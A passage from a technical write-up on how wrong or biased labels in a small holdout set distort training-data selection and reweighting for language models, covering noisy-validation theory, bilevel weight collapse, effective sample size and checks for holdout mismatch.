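$$\text{measured error} = \text{true error} \times \left(1 - \frac{c\,\eta}{c-1}\right) + \eta$$

Even when some holdout labels are wrong, the better of two models will have the lower measured error, given enough examples, if every wrong class is equally likely, the noise rate is the same for all inputs, and the correct label remains the most common one. Toner and Storkey also prove that no other kind of noise guarantees the right choice from every possible set of models.

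Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, allow some classes to be noisier than others. They prove that the classifier with the highest accuracy on noisy labels is also the best on clean ones, under three conditions:

- The chance of each wrong label depends only on the true class, and not on anything else about the input.
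- Within each class, the correct label is more common than any particular wrong label.
- A perfect classifier is among those compared.

The last condition is the most restrictive. The theorem shows that noisy accuracy can identify a perfect classifier if there is one, and that a classifier close to the maximum noisy accuracy is close to perfect. It does not guarantee that noisy accuracy will rank two mediocre classifiers correctly, which is the comparison developers usually face.

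Validation with noisy labels often works better in practice than these guarantees suggest. On Clothing-1M, Chen, Ye and colleagues used either 14,000 images with clean labels or 14,000 with the dataset's ordinary noisy labels to choose between versions of a classifier. With standard training, the chosen classifier was about 69% accurate in both cases.

Toner and Storkey deliberately corrupted both the training and validation sets, then used the validation set to decide when to stop training. They tested six loss functions on each of ten noisy image datasets, which included several kinds of uneven noise for which their theory offers no guarantee. In 93% of these settings, stopping by accuracy on noisy validation data did at least as well as stopping by accuracy on clean data, or the two results were within each other's margin of error. The method failed with decision trees, a simpler kind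 of classifier. When 42% of labels were wrong in a regular pattern, the tree with the highest accuracy on noisy labels was 18 points less accurate on clean labels than the best available tree.

These experiments come closest to testing a corrupted holdout set, but choosing when to stop training is easier than selecting data. Early stopping chooses among at most 150 versions of one model, and wrong validation labels can at worst lead to an inferior version being chosen. A data selector scores thousands of candidates, and the model then trains on the ones that wrong labels helped to select. The experiments also measure accuracy, where a wrong label can lower a model's score by at most one point. Most selectors use negative log-likelihood, where one confident prediction that disagrees with a wrong label can outweigh many ordinary examples.

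### Errors that share a pattern

Suppose the better response is the longer one in half of the holdout pairs and the shorter one in the other half. Annotators who favour length judge every pair correctly when the longer response is better but get 60% of the others wrong, so their overall error rate is 30%. We can compare two models, one that ranks 80% of both kinds of pair correctly and one that always prefers the longer response.

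| | Careful model | Length-loving model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 50% |
| Measured with 30% random flips | 62% | 50% |
| Measured with 30% length-biased errors | 62% | 80% |

Both cases have the same number of errors, but the biased errors reverse the ranking. More pairs from the same annotators would only make the wrong result look more certain.

A weaker bias can also put the length-loving model ahead. If annotators get only 40% of the second half wrong, every pair is still more likely to have the right label than the wrong one, but the careful model scores 68% and the length-loving model 70%. A perfect model would score 80%, but none is available to choose. The noise also violates the first condition of Chen, Ye and colleagues' theorem, because the chance of an error depends on the lengths of the two responses.

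Gradients show how the bias reaches the training data. The change a model learns from a pair of responses can be written as two numbers, one for quality and one for length. A correct judgement gives (1, 1) if the better response is longer and (1, −1) if it is shorter. A wrong judgement flips both signs.

- With correct labels, the average over the holdout set is (1, 0).
- With 30% random flips, it is (0.4, 0).
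- With the 30% of length-biased errors, it is (0.4, 0.6).

A candidate that teaches only quality, (1, 0), scores 0.4 with either kind of error. A candidate that teaches only length, (0, 1), scores 0 with random flips but 0.6 with the biased errors, so the biased errors make the selector rank it above the quality candidate. Annotators who reward flattery would similarly raise the scores of candidates that teach agreeable answers.

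An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows a model picking up a trait of the holdout set, in this case short answers about sports. The sports answers averaged 62 tokens, compared with 86 for other subjects, and 16% of them had five tokens or fewer, compared with 4%. When asked whether there are sports where it helps to be small, a model trained without reweighting answered in a sentence about wrestling, while the model trained with reweighting answered "Polo." Both models had trained on the same examples, so the weights probably caused the difference.

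Short answers were a real feature of the target data here, so the selector was correct to favor them. But it would also have favored them if annotators had written short answers only to save time. The test would not have revealed the problem, because the test answers came from the same source and GPT-4o was instructed to choose the answer closer to the reference, "not necessarily the higher quality".

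Another example from Zhang and colleagues shows that a score can diverge from accuracy. The task is to name the types of facial recognition used in security systems. One answer lists four, including 3D and thermal imaging, and scored 5.56. Another includes fingerprints and iris scans, which are not facial recognition, and scored 15.40. Zhang and colleagues say higher scores reflect clearer structure and more precise content, but that is hard to see in this case.

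### What a clean holdout set can repair

*Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) was an early demonstration with neural networks. *Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning* (2019) describes the 2018 method as bilevel reweighting with a separate clean set as the holdout set.

Zhang and colleagues applied the idea in their GSM8K test, with 1,000 clean holdout examples. They corrupted 40% of the other training examples by deleting the reasoning steps, shuffling them or having a weaker model rewrite them. They then trained two language models and measured the share of test problems each solved.

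| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 75.3% | 80.5% |
| Trained on the original data | 81.9% | 83.3% |
| Trained on the corrupted data | 52.8% | 62.4% |
| Corrupted data, in-context reweighting | 80.0% | 83.0% |
| Corrupted data, reducible holdout loss | 79.5% | 81.2% |
| Corrupted data, top 5% chosen by LESS | 77.6% | 80.8% |

For LLaMA-3-8B, in-context reweighting recovered 27 of the 29 points lost to corruption. Most of that recovery came from avoiding harm, since leaving the model untrained would have recovered 22.5 points. Reweighting beat the untrained model by 4.7 points for LLaMA-3-8B and 2.5 for Qwen-3-8B. Without a result for a model trained on the 1,000 clean examples alone, we can't tell how much the corrupted pool added.

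*Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (2026) compares reweighting with using the validation examples alone on a small optimisation problem with 200 training examples and 50 validation examples. At a corruption rate of 0.5, using the validation examples alone gave the lowest average loss, although its lead over reweighting was within the noise.

The GSM8K experiment shows that a clean holdout set can repair a badly corrupted pool, but it doesn't test a noisy holdout set. If the 1,000 holdout solutions had also lacked their reasoning steps, candidates with the same defect would have scored higher, because a candidate's score depends on how much more probable it makes the holdout answers.

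Other tests also study noise in the training data rather than in the holdout set. Yang and colleagues gave 40% of the images in a candidate pool random labels and found that TACS lost less accuracy than gradient-based selectors. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a clean validation set to find mislabelled training images. It also proves a bound on how often a method misjudges whether a training example helps or harms, and the bound gets weaker as the validation loss rises. Wrong validation labels would raise that loss for a good model. But the bound defines help and harm by the loss on the given validation set, so a method could make no errors by this definition and still rate examples that teach wrong answers as helpful.

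*First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) also added noise to the training data, but its way of combining scores could limit some holdout errors. The method ranks the training examples separately for each validation example and adds up the ranks, so a single validation example with a very long gradient can't dominate. It also ignores validation examples that the model gets wrong. This removes mislabeled examples when the model predicts the right answer, but it also removes the hard cases that the model most needs to learn, and keeps any example whose wrong label matches the model's prediction.

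*Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) lists the effect of the validation set's quality and bias as not yet fully understood. A direct test would keep the pool and a clean audit set fixed and corrupt only the holdout set, at several rates, first with random label flips and then with errors that share a pattern. Comparing the results would show whether real selectors behave as the calculations above predict.

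### Cleaning the holdout set

A holdout set is small enough for people to check by hand. They can start with double annotation, where two people judge each example without seeing the other's answer. If the two disagree on 32% of pairs and their errors are independent, the formula above gives each an error rate of 20%. Only about 6% of the pairs they agree on are then labeled wrongly. A third person should settle the pairs they disagree on, since discarding them would remove many of the close calls.

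For random errors alone, double annotation is not always the best use of time. At a 20% error rate, 1,000 judgements on 1,000 different pairs carry about as much information as 360 correct pairs. Using the same 1,000 judgements to check 500 pairs twice, and keeping the 340 on which both annotators agree, gives the equivalent of about 265 correct pairs. New pairs are therefore the better choice if they take no work to produce. For the tax helpline, where an expert has to write each reply, a second check takes much less work than a new example.

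Agreement between annotators does not protect against a bias they share. In the length example, each annotator was wrong on 60% of the pairs where the shorter response was better. Two such annotators agree on 52% of those pairs, and 69% of the agreed judgements are wrong. The second judge should therefore be someone unlikely to share the bias, such as a specialist working from written criteria. The specialist can also help by judging a random sample, so that how often the longer response wins there can be compared with the original judgements. In the example, the longer response wins 80% of the original judgements and should win 50%.

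The next step is to review the holdout examples that have the most effect on the selection. For a selector that uses the dot product with the mean gradient, the effect of holdout example $j$ is

$$c_j = \frac{1}{m}\,\big\langle g_{h_j},\ \bar{g}_{\text{sel}} - \bar{g}_{\text{rest}} \big\rangle$$

where $g_{h_j}$ is its gradient, and $\bar{g}_{\text{sel}}$ and $\bar{g}_{\text{rest}}$ are the mean gradients of the selected and rejected candidates. The effects of all $m$ examples add up to the gap in average score between the two groups. In the earlier case of nine correct examples with gradient (1, 1) and a mislabelled one with (1, −8), the selector preferred the candidate (1, 0) to (0, 1) by 0.9. The nine correct examples contribute nothing to that gap, and the mislabelled one contributes all of it. For the in-context method, a developer can instead count how many highly weighted candidates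 had a given holdout example in their prompt.

The last step is to remove one example at a time, rescore the pool and see which selected candidates change. Removing the mislabelled example restores the mean gradient to (1, 1), and the two candidates tie. This takes little computation if the gradients are stored. LESS scores its pool in under a minute, so removing each of its 285 MMLU examples in turn would take less than five hours. Methods that train on the holdout set, such as TACS, need a new training run for each removal, so removing examples in groups is more practical.

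Finding shared errors also requires removing examples in groups. If 30 examples repeat the same outdated tax threshold, removing one leaves 29 that favour the same candidates, and the selection barely changes. Removing all the examples from one annotator, source or period is more likely to reveal the problem.

A large effect is a reason to check an example but doesn't show that its answer is wrong, since a correct example can also have a large effect if it is the only one of a rare kind of case. The reviewer should correct a wrong answer and keep a right one, ideally without knowing which candidates the example favours. Reviewing some randomly chosen examples as well gives an estimate of how many errors remain.

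Automatic cleaning can leave wrong labels in a holdout set that human reviewers could correct. *Maximising the Utility of Validation Sets for Imbalanced Noisy-label Meta-learning* (2022) builds a validation set from noisy training data by choosing examples that are informative, balanced between classes and likely to have correct labels. The paper acknowledges a risk of confirmation bias, because the same model that learns from the examples also judges which labels look right. *Interactive Reweighting for Mitigating Label Quality Issues* (2023) notes that reweighting gets worse when automatically chosen validation examples have wrong labels or don't cover the full variety of the data. It shows experts how the validation and training examples are related, so that they can correct labels and add missing kinds of case.

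## How strongly to select

Checking a holdout set by hand rarely removes every fault. The harm from the remaining faults depends on how strictly the selector follows the set, which the developer can choose. A strict selector keeps only a few top-scoring candidates for training, while a mild one gives low scorers almost as much weight as the rest. Stricter selection fits the training data more closely to the holdout set, including its wrong labels, gaps and chance peculiarities.

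### Effective sample size

The effective sample size measures how evenly a selector spreads its weights $w_i$ over the candidates. *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) credits the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish (1965):

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals the number of candidates if all weights are equal, and 1 if a single candidate has all the weight. If the candidates' gradients contain independent noise of equal size, their weighted average is as noisy as a plain average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ gradients.

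Suppose 500 of 10,000 candidates have weight 1 and the other 9,500 have weight 0.01. The weights add up to 595 and their squares to 500.95, so the effective sample size is 595² / 500.95, or about 707. The 9,500 low-weight candidates are 95% of the data but contribute only 16% of the weight. Dropping them would leave an effective sample size of 500.

The formula ignores quality, so 10,000 equally weighted examples count as 10,000 even if half of them are wrong. Strict selection lowers the number of examples and, if the scores are any good, raises their quality. To see how the best compromise depends on the holdout set, suppose that the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The true benefits of the candidates in deployment follow the same distribution, and their correlation with the scores is $\rho$. A candidate with score $s$ gets the weight $e^{\beta s}$, where a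 larger $\beta$ means stricter selection. In a large pool of $n$ candidates,

$$\text{average score} = \beta, \qquad \text{average true benefit} = \rho\beta, \qquad \frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} = e^{-\beta^2}$$

The benefit is proportional to $\beta$, but the effective sample size falls ever faster, to 78% of the pool at $\beta = 0.5$, 37% at 1 and 1.8% at 2. If the penalty for having fewer examples is proportional to $1/n_{\text{eff}}$, and is 0.1 for the whole pool, the best $\beta$ maximises $\rho\beta - 0.1\,e^{\beta^2}$. The correlations below are the cosines calculated earlier for a noise-to-signal ratio of 10.

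| Holdout examples | Correlation ρ | Best β | Best effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 53% of the pool |
| 100 | 0.71 | 1.09 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.18 | 25% |

The penalty of 0.1 is invented, but a less reliable holdout set calls for milder selection whatever the penalty. Mismatch also lowers $\rho$, but unlike sampling noise, it does not show up when the developer compares two halves of the holdout set. If $\rho$ is negative, any selection makes the model worse, and stricter selection makes it worse still.

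### Soft weights and hard cut-offs

Zhang and colleagues compared their default method, which gives every candidate in a batch a weight between 0 and 1, with keeping only the candidates that score above a certain percentile. GPT-4o judged which model's answers to sports questions were closer to the target.

| Candidates kept | Share of the pool | Win rate against soft weights |
|---|---|---|
| Above the 50th percentile | 50% | 40.8% |
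| Above the 75th percentile | 25% | 48.7% |
| Above the 90th percentile | 10% | 40.1% |

All three cut-offs did worse than soft weights, but they also selected much more strictly. If the scores in a batch are roughly normal and the lowest is two standard deviations below the mean, the soft weights have an effective sample size of about 80% of the batch. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of soft weighting from the effect of milder selection.

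Strictness alone doesn't explain the results either, since the mildest cut-off would then have come closest to the soft weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest that keeping some lower-scoring examples helps and keeping too many hurts. But under the same assumption about the scores, the soft weights give 59% of the total weight to the bottom three quarters of candidates, compared with 50% for the cut-off at the median. The result for the 75th percentile is nearly a tie, given a standard error of about 0.9 points from the choice of questions. The comparison covers one three-billion-parameter model and one dataset, so differences between training runs may account for some of the pattern. The test questions also came from the same source as the holdout set, so the results can't show which approach is safer when the two differ.

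The formula for soft weights also matters. Zhang and colleagues rescale scores linearly instead of using softmax, which makes weights proportional to $e^{s}$, because exponentials exaggerate differences. For a batch of four candidates with scores 0, 1, 2 and 4, the linear weights are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, with an effective sample size of 2.3. Softmax gives the last candidate 83% of the weight, with an effective sample size of 1.4. However, with linear weights, one extreme score in a batch pushes all the other weights towards zero, and a wrong holdout label could produce such a score.

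### When bilevel weights collapse

When a selector computes its scores only once, the strength of selection is fixed in advance. Bilevel methods adjust the weights throughout training, so the selection can become much stricter than the developer intended. *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization* (Ivanova and Ablin, 2023) showed that these methods can end up putting nearly all the weight on a few examples.

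The risk arises because practical methods update the model and the weights together, instead of training the model to completion for every set of weights. One common rule multiplies each weight by a factor and then rescales the weights to add up to 1:

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\, e^{\eta_w a_i}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{\eta_w a_j}}$$

Here $\eta_w$ is the learning rate for the weights, and $a_i$ measures how well the gradient of candidate $i$ aligns with the holdout gradient, adjusted for the curvature of the training loss. If the model barely changes between updates, the $a_i$ barely change either, and small differences between them compound. If two candidates start with equal weight and have alignments of 1.0 and 0.9, a learning rate of 0.1 gives the first 2.7 times the weight of the second after 100 updates and 22,000 times after 1,000. A model that learned faster would soon learn what it could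 from the first candidate, and that candidate's advantage would shrink.

Ivanova and Ablin prove that with a frozen model and the same curvature for every example, all the weight goes to the candidates with the highest alignment, usually just one. If the curvature varies and the weights converge, the number of non-zero weights is in general at most the number of model parameters. A language model has far more parameters than there are candidates, so this limit has little effect. The theory also assumes a strongly convex training loss, which has a single minimum, unlike the loss of a neural network.

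Their main experiment used 8,000 training images of handwritten digits, 90% of them mislabelled, a clean holdout set and a linear classifier. They varied the ratio between the learning rate for the weights and the learning rate for the model:

- At very low ratios, the weights had hardly moved by the end of training, and accuracy was about 10%.
- At ratios from 0.1 to 100, the weights identified the clean images, and accuracy came close to that of a classifier trained on those 800 images alone. Training at a ratio of 0.1 took about 1,000 times as long as at 100.
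- At much higher ratios, accuracy fell and the weights became extremely uneven, until a single image had all the weight.

Slower weight updates are therefore one remedy, though they make training longer, and later work offers others. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (Du, Zhao and Li, 2026) proves that weights updated by addition instead of multiplication also collapse onto one example if the alignments stay constant. In practice the collapse was only partial, and the top example in a batch of 64 or 256 took 5% to 25% of the total weight. When one example in a batch of 64 has 25% of the weight, the effective sample size is at most 14.

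Their remedy combines larger batches, in which the weights stayed more even, with a small network that computes each weight from features of the example. On four image benchmarks, where the task was to select synthetic training images, the combination improved results by 5.49% on average over training without selection. Larger batches alone or better features alone gave little or no improvement.

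For language models, *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* adds a penalty for uneven weights to the holdout objective. With $p_i$ for each candidate's share of the total weight, the penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

which is lowest when all shares are equal. In a test with Llama 3.1 on general instruction data, the penalty raised the effective sample size from 20.6% to 78.3% of the pool. The top 5% of candidates had held 42% of the weight, and the penalty reduced this to 13%. However, the method then ranks the candidates by weight and keeps only the top share, so the final selection can still be strict. The penalty mainly makes the ranking more reliable, because weights close to zero are hard to tell apart. The more even weights also don't show by themselves that the resulting model is better.

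Another approach is to learn fewer weights. *ScaleBiO* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) learns one weight per data source. In a small test with GPT-2, one source had 1,000 clean examples and the other had 9,000 examples with every answer replaced by a full stop. The method gave the bad source almost no weight. This test was easy because each source was either all good or all bad. A single weight per source cannot separate good examples from bad ones within that source.

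*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) instead computes each example's weight from a small number of fixed features, so it can also weight new examples without repeating the optimisation. The selector cannot single out one candidate unless that candidate's features are unusual. But a bad holdout example that shifts the weight on a feature affects every candidate with that feature, as with the learned scorer in DataRater.

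### How the choice rule divides the budget

Two selectors can keep the same number of candidates but divide them differently among the holdout examples. Suppose the tax helpline has two holdout examples, one about a filing deadline and one about identity fraud. The pool contains 1,000 candidates whose similarity to the deadline question is between 0.7 and 0.9, and 300 whose similarity to the fraud question is between 0.4 and 0.6. Each selector keeps 500 candidates.

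Greedy round-robin gives each question 250 candidates. The doubly greedy rule gives all 500 places to the deadline question because the best fraud candidate scores 0.6, below the worst deadline candidate, even though no other candidate would teach the model more about fraud. With unbalanced optimal transport, the fraud question keeps most of its share if the penalty for leaving a holdout example unmatched is high. If the penalty is low, the rule may treat the question as an outlier.

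The doubly greedy rule fails here because it compares similarities across holdout examples. A similarity of 0.6 may be poor for one example and the best available for another. Nayak and colleagues suggest this is why the rule did badly in their tests, but they did not measure how many holdout examples it selected data for.

Round-robin selection protects rare cases, but it also gives a full share of candidates to holdout examples that are wrongly labelled or resemble nothing in the pool.

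### Balancing influence across tasks

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, measured this kind of imbalance in LESS, which averages each candidate's scores within each task and keeps the highest average. They used the same number of holdout examples for each of seven tests, which covered programming, mathematics, logic, knowledge and following instructions. Scores were much higher for some tests than for others, and more of the candidates LESS selected had their highest score on MMLU than on any other test. Even so, with 15% of the pool, LESS reached 64.6 on MMLU, compared with 65.1 for random data.

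Answer length may be part of the reason. Excluding IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the tests with shorter answers tended to have higher average scores, and MMLU has the shortest answers. Within each test, however, shorter answers did not clearly go with higher scores. A test's high scores may therefore partly reflect its format rather than how much the model could learn.

Their method, BIDS, makes two changes. It first puts the scores for each holdout example on the same scale. If $A_{ij}$ is the score of candidate $i$ for holdout example $j$, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of all candidates' scores for that example, the new score is

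$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij} - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

In the helpline case, the best fraud candidate would then score as high as the best deadline candidate if each stood out equally from the pool. BIDS then picks candidates one at a time. At each step, it takes the remaining candidate that, on any single holdout example, improves most over the average of those already chosen. Once the selection covers deadlines well, another deadline candidate adds little, so BIDS is likely to pick a fraud candidate next.

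The table gives average scores over the seven tests for Llama-3-8B.

| Share of the pool kept | Random | LESS | Same scale only | Full BIDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43.4 | 43.9 | 44.3 | 44.6 |
| 10% | 44.9 | 44.4 | 45.6 | 46.0 |
| 15% | 45.7 | 45.2 | 45.7 | 46.1 |

BIDS beat LESS and random selection at every budget, and both changes helped. But the gains over random data were small and came largely from IFEval, where BIDS scored 22.6 and random data 18.8 at the largest budget. On the other six tests together, the advantage over random data was 0.8 points with 5% of the pool, 0.4 with 10% and −0.2 with 15%.

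Balancing stops holdout examples from dominating the selection just because their scores are large, and many of those examples would be mislabelled. But it also ensures that every example influences the selection, including mislabelled ones. If no candidate is very relevant to an example, its scores vary little, and dividing by a small $\sigma_j$ magnifies what may be only noise. Balancing also requires a separate score for every pair of candidate and holdout example, and it cannot help with kinds of cases missing from the holdout set.

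### Why the advantage over random choice shrinks

A larger budget makes selection milder, because the selector has to accept lower-scoring candidates. If scores are normally distributed, the average score of the chosen candidates is 2.06 standard deviations above the pool average when the selector keeps 5%, 1.27 when it keeps 25%, 0.80 when it keeps half, and 0 when it keeps everything.

Theorem 6.2 in the paper by Nayak and colleagues sets an upper limit on the advantage. It compares a random sample $R$ of $B$ candidates, drawn with replacement, with the subset $S^*$ of the same size that has the smallest Wasserstein distance $W$ to the holdout set $H$. Let $\Delta$ be the largest distance between any two candidates in the pool $D$, and $d$ the number of dimensions, which must be at least three. With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$,

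$$L_T(\theta_R) - L_T(\theta_{S^*}) \le C\left(C_d\,\Delta\,B^{-1/d} + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2B}} + W(D,H) + W(S^*,H)\right)$$

where $L_T$ is the average test loss, $C$ is a constant and $C_d$ depends only on $d$. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The training loss is strongly convex in the model's parameters.
- The test loss changes at most in proportion to a change in the parameters.
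- The gradient for an example changes at most in proportion to a change in the example.

Neural networks violate the first assumption. The first two terms in the brackets shrink as the budget grows, because a larger random sample resembles the pool more closely. The distance from the pool to the holdout set doesn't shrink, so the limit stays well above zero even if $S^*$ is the whole pool, where selection has no advantage left.

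The first term also shrinks very slowly in high dimensions. With the 8,192 dimensions of the gradient representations, raising the budget from 500 to 10,000 lowers $B^{-1/d}$ by only 0.04%. Even in ten dimensions, it would fall by just 26%. On MMLU-Pro, the measured gap in loss between LESS-based selection and random choice shrank as the budget grew, which agrees with the theorem in direction, but the simpler explanation is that good candidates run out.

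The limit restricts how much selection can help compared with random data, but not how much it can hurt. With a bad holdout set, the left side of the inequality can be negative, and the harm is then greatest when the budget is small.

### Adding random data and limiting the weights

A developer can weaken the holdout set's influence by choosing part of the training data at random. If half the data are random, the average score of the full training set is only half as far from the pool average as that of the selected half, and any bias towards the holdout set's faults is also halved.

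Lowering the cut-off also makes selection milder, but it adds the next-best candidates and still excludes the kinds of examples that score lowest. Random data include those kinds in proportion to their share of the pool. If 250 of 500 selected examples are random, a kind that makes up 1% of the pool has a 92% chance of appearing at least once among them. One or two examples may not teach the model much, but a larger budget would include more.

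Adding random data brings in the pool's errors along with its variety. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* combines selected and clinician-checked examples with 50,000 unscreened ones to keep broad medical coverage. The unscreened examples came from a collection in which a language model rated only 28% of the answers as relatively safe. Raising the weight of the safety data shifted the balance from medical ability towards safety, so the mixture does control the strength of selection. The paper does not test a faulty holdout set. *Train on Validation* also fills half its budget at random in its main experiments, but its comparison with LESS doesn't separate the effect of the random half from that of the scores.

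Limiting the weights is another way to make selection milder. *Locally Optimized Random Forests* (2019) describes raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1, chosen to give a target effective sample size. If 500 candidates have weight 1 and 9,500 have weight 0.01, taking square roots raises the lower weights to 0.1 and the effective sample size from 707 to about 3,530. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) instead shifts weight between examples until the effective sample size reaches a required minimum.

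Very uneven weights can make a model worse even when they favor the right examples. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) tested models on data whose inputs had a different distribution from the training inputs. It weighted the training examples by the exact correction for that difference, which a real developer would have to estimate. Discarding some input features first made the weights more even and often produced better models. This supports limiting the weights in general, but the experiments did not involve language models or a small holdout set. A limit also weakens correct preferences as much as wrong ones and leaves the ranking of candidates unchanged.

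### Stopping by a second holdout set

Bilevel weights can be good partway through training and bad at the end. In a small regression problem, Ivanova and Ablin used 500 training points from two groups, only one of which matched the holdout set. Between about 1,000 and 5,000 updates, the weights favoured the matching group and were still spread across many points. The model adapted more slowly than the weights, and by the time it caught up, only a few points had any weight left. A new model trained with the earlier weights would have been more accurate.

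A developer could look for that stage with a second holdout set that isn't used to adjust the weights. They would save the weights at intervals, train a fresh model with each saved version, and keep the version whose model has the lowest loss on the second set. They could choose a percentile cut-off or a share of random data the same way. This method requires several training runs and leaves fewer trusted examples for the first set. Splitting 200 examples equally between the two sets makes the sampling error in the first set's mean gradient about 40% larger.

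Ivanova and Ablin did not test this procedure, so their result makes it plausible but does not show that it works for language models. The procedure should catch weights that overfit to a few holdout examples. If both sets come from the same source, it will miss the errors and gaps they share. The second set is also no longer independent once it has been used to choose the strength, so it cannot serve as the audit set.

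### Protecting the worst group

The guards above mostly reduce how far selection moves the model. A different objective can change the direction. *One Algorithm, Two Goals* (2026) adds a term for abilities that the model already has:

$$L_{\text{val}}(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{prior}}(\theta)$$

In the earlier example, selection raised the advice score by 10 points and lowered the refusal score by 20. If refusals are the prior ability, the combined score changes by $10 - 20\lambda$, so a developer using any $\lambda$ above 0.5 would reject the selection. The developer has to know which abilities to protect and how much they matter.

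Group distributionally robust optimisation avoids setting those proportions. It divides the holdout set into groups and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta(w))$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$ and $\theta(w)$ is the model trained with weights $w$. In the same example, the worst score was 70 before selection, for advice, and 60 afterwards, for refusals. This objective therefore rejects the change whatever the proportions in the holdout set, provided that it contains refusals at all.

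Small groups make the objective unreliable. If 100 holdout examples form five groups of 20 and the loss has a standard deviation of 1, each group's average loss has a standard error of 0.22. Even if all five groups have the same true loss, the highest of the five measured averages will overestimate it by 0.26 on average, and the selector will then favour candidates that suit that group's particular 20 examples. A group with many wrong labels would have a high loss that good training data can't reduce, so the selector could keep choosing data for that group throughout. Some groups also have higher losses just because their answers are harder to predict, so it may be better to compare each group's loss with its own loss before selection.

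Pan and colleagues describe DoReMi, which uses robust optimisation to set the proportions of different kinds of text in training data without knowing the later tasks. DoReMi's groups are parts of a large pool. The approach is plausible for groups of 20 trusted examples but still needs a direct test.

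## Testing for a mismatch

Milder selection and worst-group objectives limit the harm from a faulty holdout set but don't detect the fault. Four checks can find some faults before the final training run, with few or no new labels. After training, a developer can test the model on an audit set, which takes more work but measures performance directly.

### Selecting with each half of the holdout set

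The simplest check is to split the holdout set in two, select training data with each half, and count how many candidates the two selections share. The split should be random within each kind of case, so that both halves have the same proportion of each kind.

Two random selections of $B$ candidates from a pool of $n$ share $B^2/n$ on average. For 500 out of 10,000, that is 25 candidates, or 5%, and the number rarely falls below 15 or rises above 35. An overlap above that range shows that the halves have something in common, but not that the selection is accurate. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the selector keeps the top 5%, the overlap depends on the correlation between the two sets of scores:

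| Correlation between scores | Candidates shared |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.4 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 64% |

In the earlier helpline example, the gradients of the two halves of the holdout set, 100 calls each, had a cosine of 0.4. If candidates' gradients vary equally in all directions, the two sets of scores also have a correlation of 0.4, and the two selections share 19% of their candidates. This overlap understates how well the full holdout set selects, because each half is smaller and the errors of both halves reduce the overlap. The gradient of all 200 calls had a cosine of 0.76 with the deployment gradient, so their selection would share about 45% of its candidates with the ideal one.

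A low overlap may also be harmless. If the pool contains thousands of similar questions about filing deadlines, the selections made with each half can contain different questions that teach the same thing. It therefore helps to compare the share of each source or kind of case in the two selections. The total variation distance summarizes these differences as half the sum of the absolute differences in shares. If deadline questions make up 60% of one selection and 50% of the other, and the rest are penalty questions, the distance is 0.1.

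For a selector with stored gradients, such as LESS, the check takes a few minutes. A high overlap doesn't show that the holdout set matches deployment, since both halves come from the same source. In the example of advice and refusals, two large halves that are each 90% advice would select nearly the same wrong candidates. Overlap would also be high if one annotator had made the same mistake throughout.

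### Comparing gradients between the halves

The cosine between the halves' mean gradients, used earlier to estimate the noise in a holdout set, may also fail to detect a mismatch. Almost any two sets of instructions push a model towards answering in the expected format, so their gradients may align even if the tasks have little in common.

Yang and colleagues correct for this when they decide how long TACS should train on the holdout set before it scores candidates. They split the holdout set into three parts, train on two of them and keep the third for testing. At the end of this training they compute

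$$\text{specificity} = \cos(g_{\text{train}},\, g_{\text{test}}) - \cos(g_{\text{train}},\, g_{\text{general}})$$

where the three vectors are the trained model's gradients on the two training parts, on the test part and on a fixed set of 100 general instructions. Each of the three parts serves once as the test part, and the combination of learning rate and training length with the highest average specificity wins.

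Suppose one holdout set has a cosine of 0.6 between its parts and 0.55 with the general instructions. Its specificity is only 0.05, so most of the agreement is unrelated to the task. Another set, with cosines of 0.4 and 0.1, has a specificity of 0.3, which indicates a clearer signal even though its parts agree less.

Yang and colleagues tried three learning rates and seven training lengths. The lowest rate scored best on the criterion for all three tasks, with two passes for MMLU and BBH and 64 for TyDiQA. Because 64 was the longest length tried, a longer one might have scored higher. The search used about 7.5 of the 58.5 GPU-hours that selection took across four pools and three tasks.

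The criterion compares settings and has no pass mark, so a developer who uses it as a check must compare its result with the result for another holdout set or size. It is also unreliable for tiny sets. TyDiQA has nine holdout examples, which leaves three in each test part, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the result may then depend on how the examples are split.

The choice of general instructions matters too. Yang and colleagues used examples in Latin script, but several TyDiQA languages use other scripts, so part of the measured difference may come from the script.

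A high value shows that the parts share something that general instructions lack. This shared element could be the skill the developer wants, but it could also be an outdated tax threshold that appears throughout the holdout set.

### Telling holdout inputs from deployment inputs

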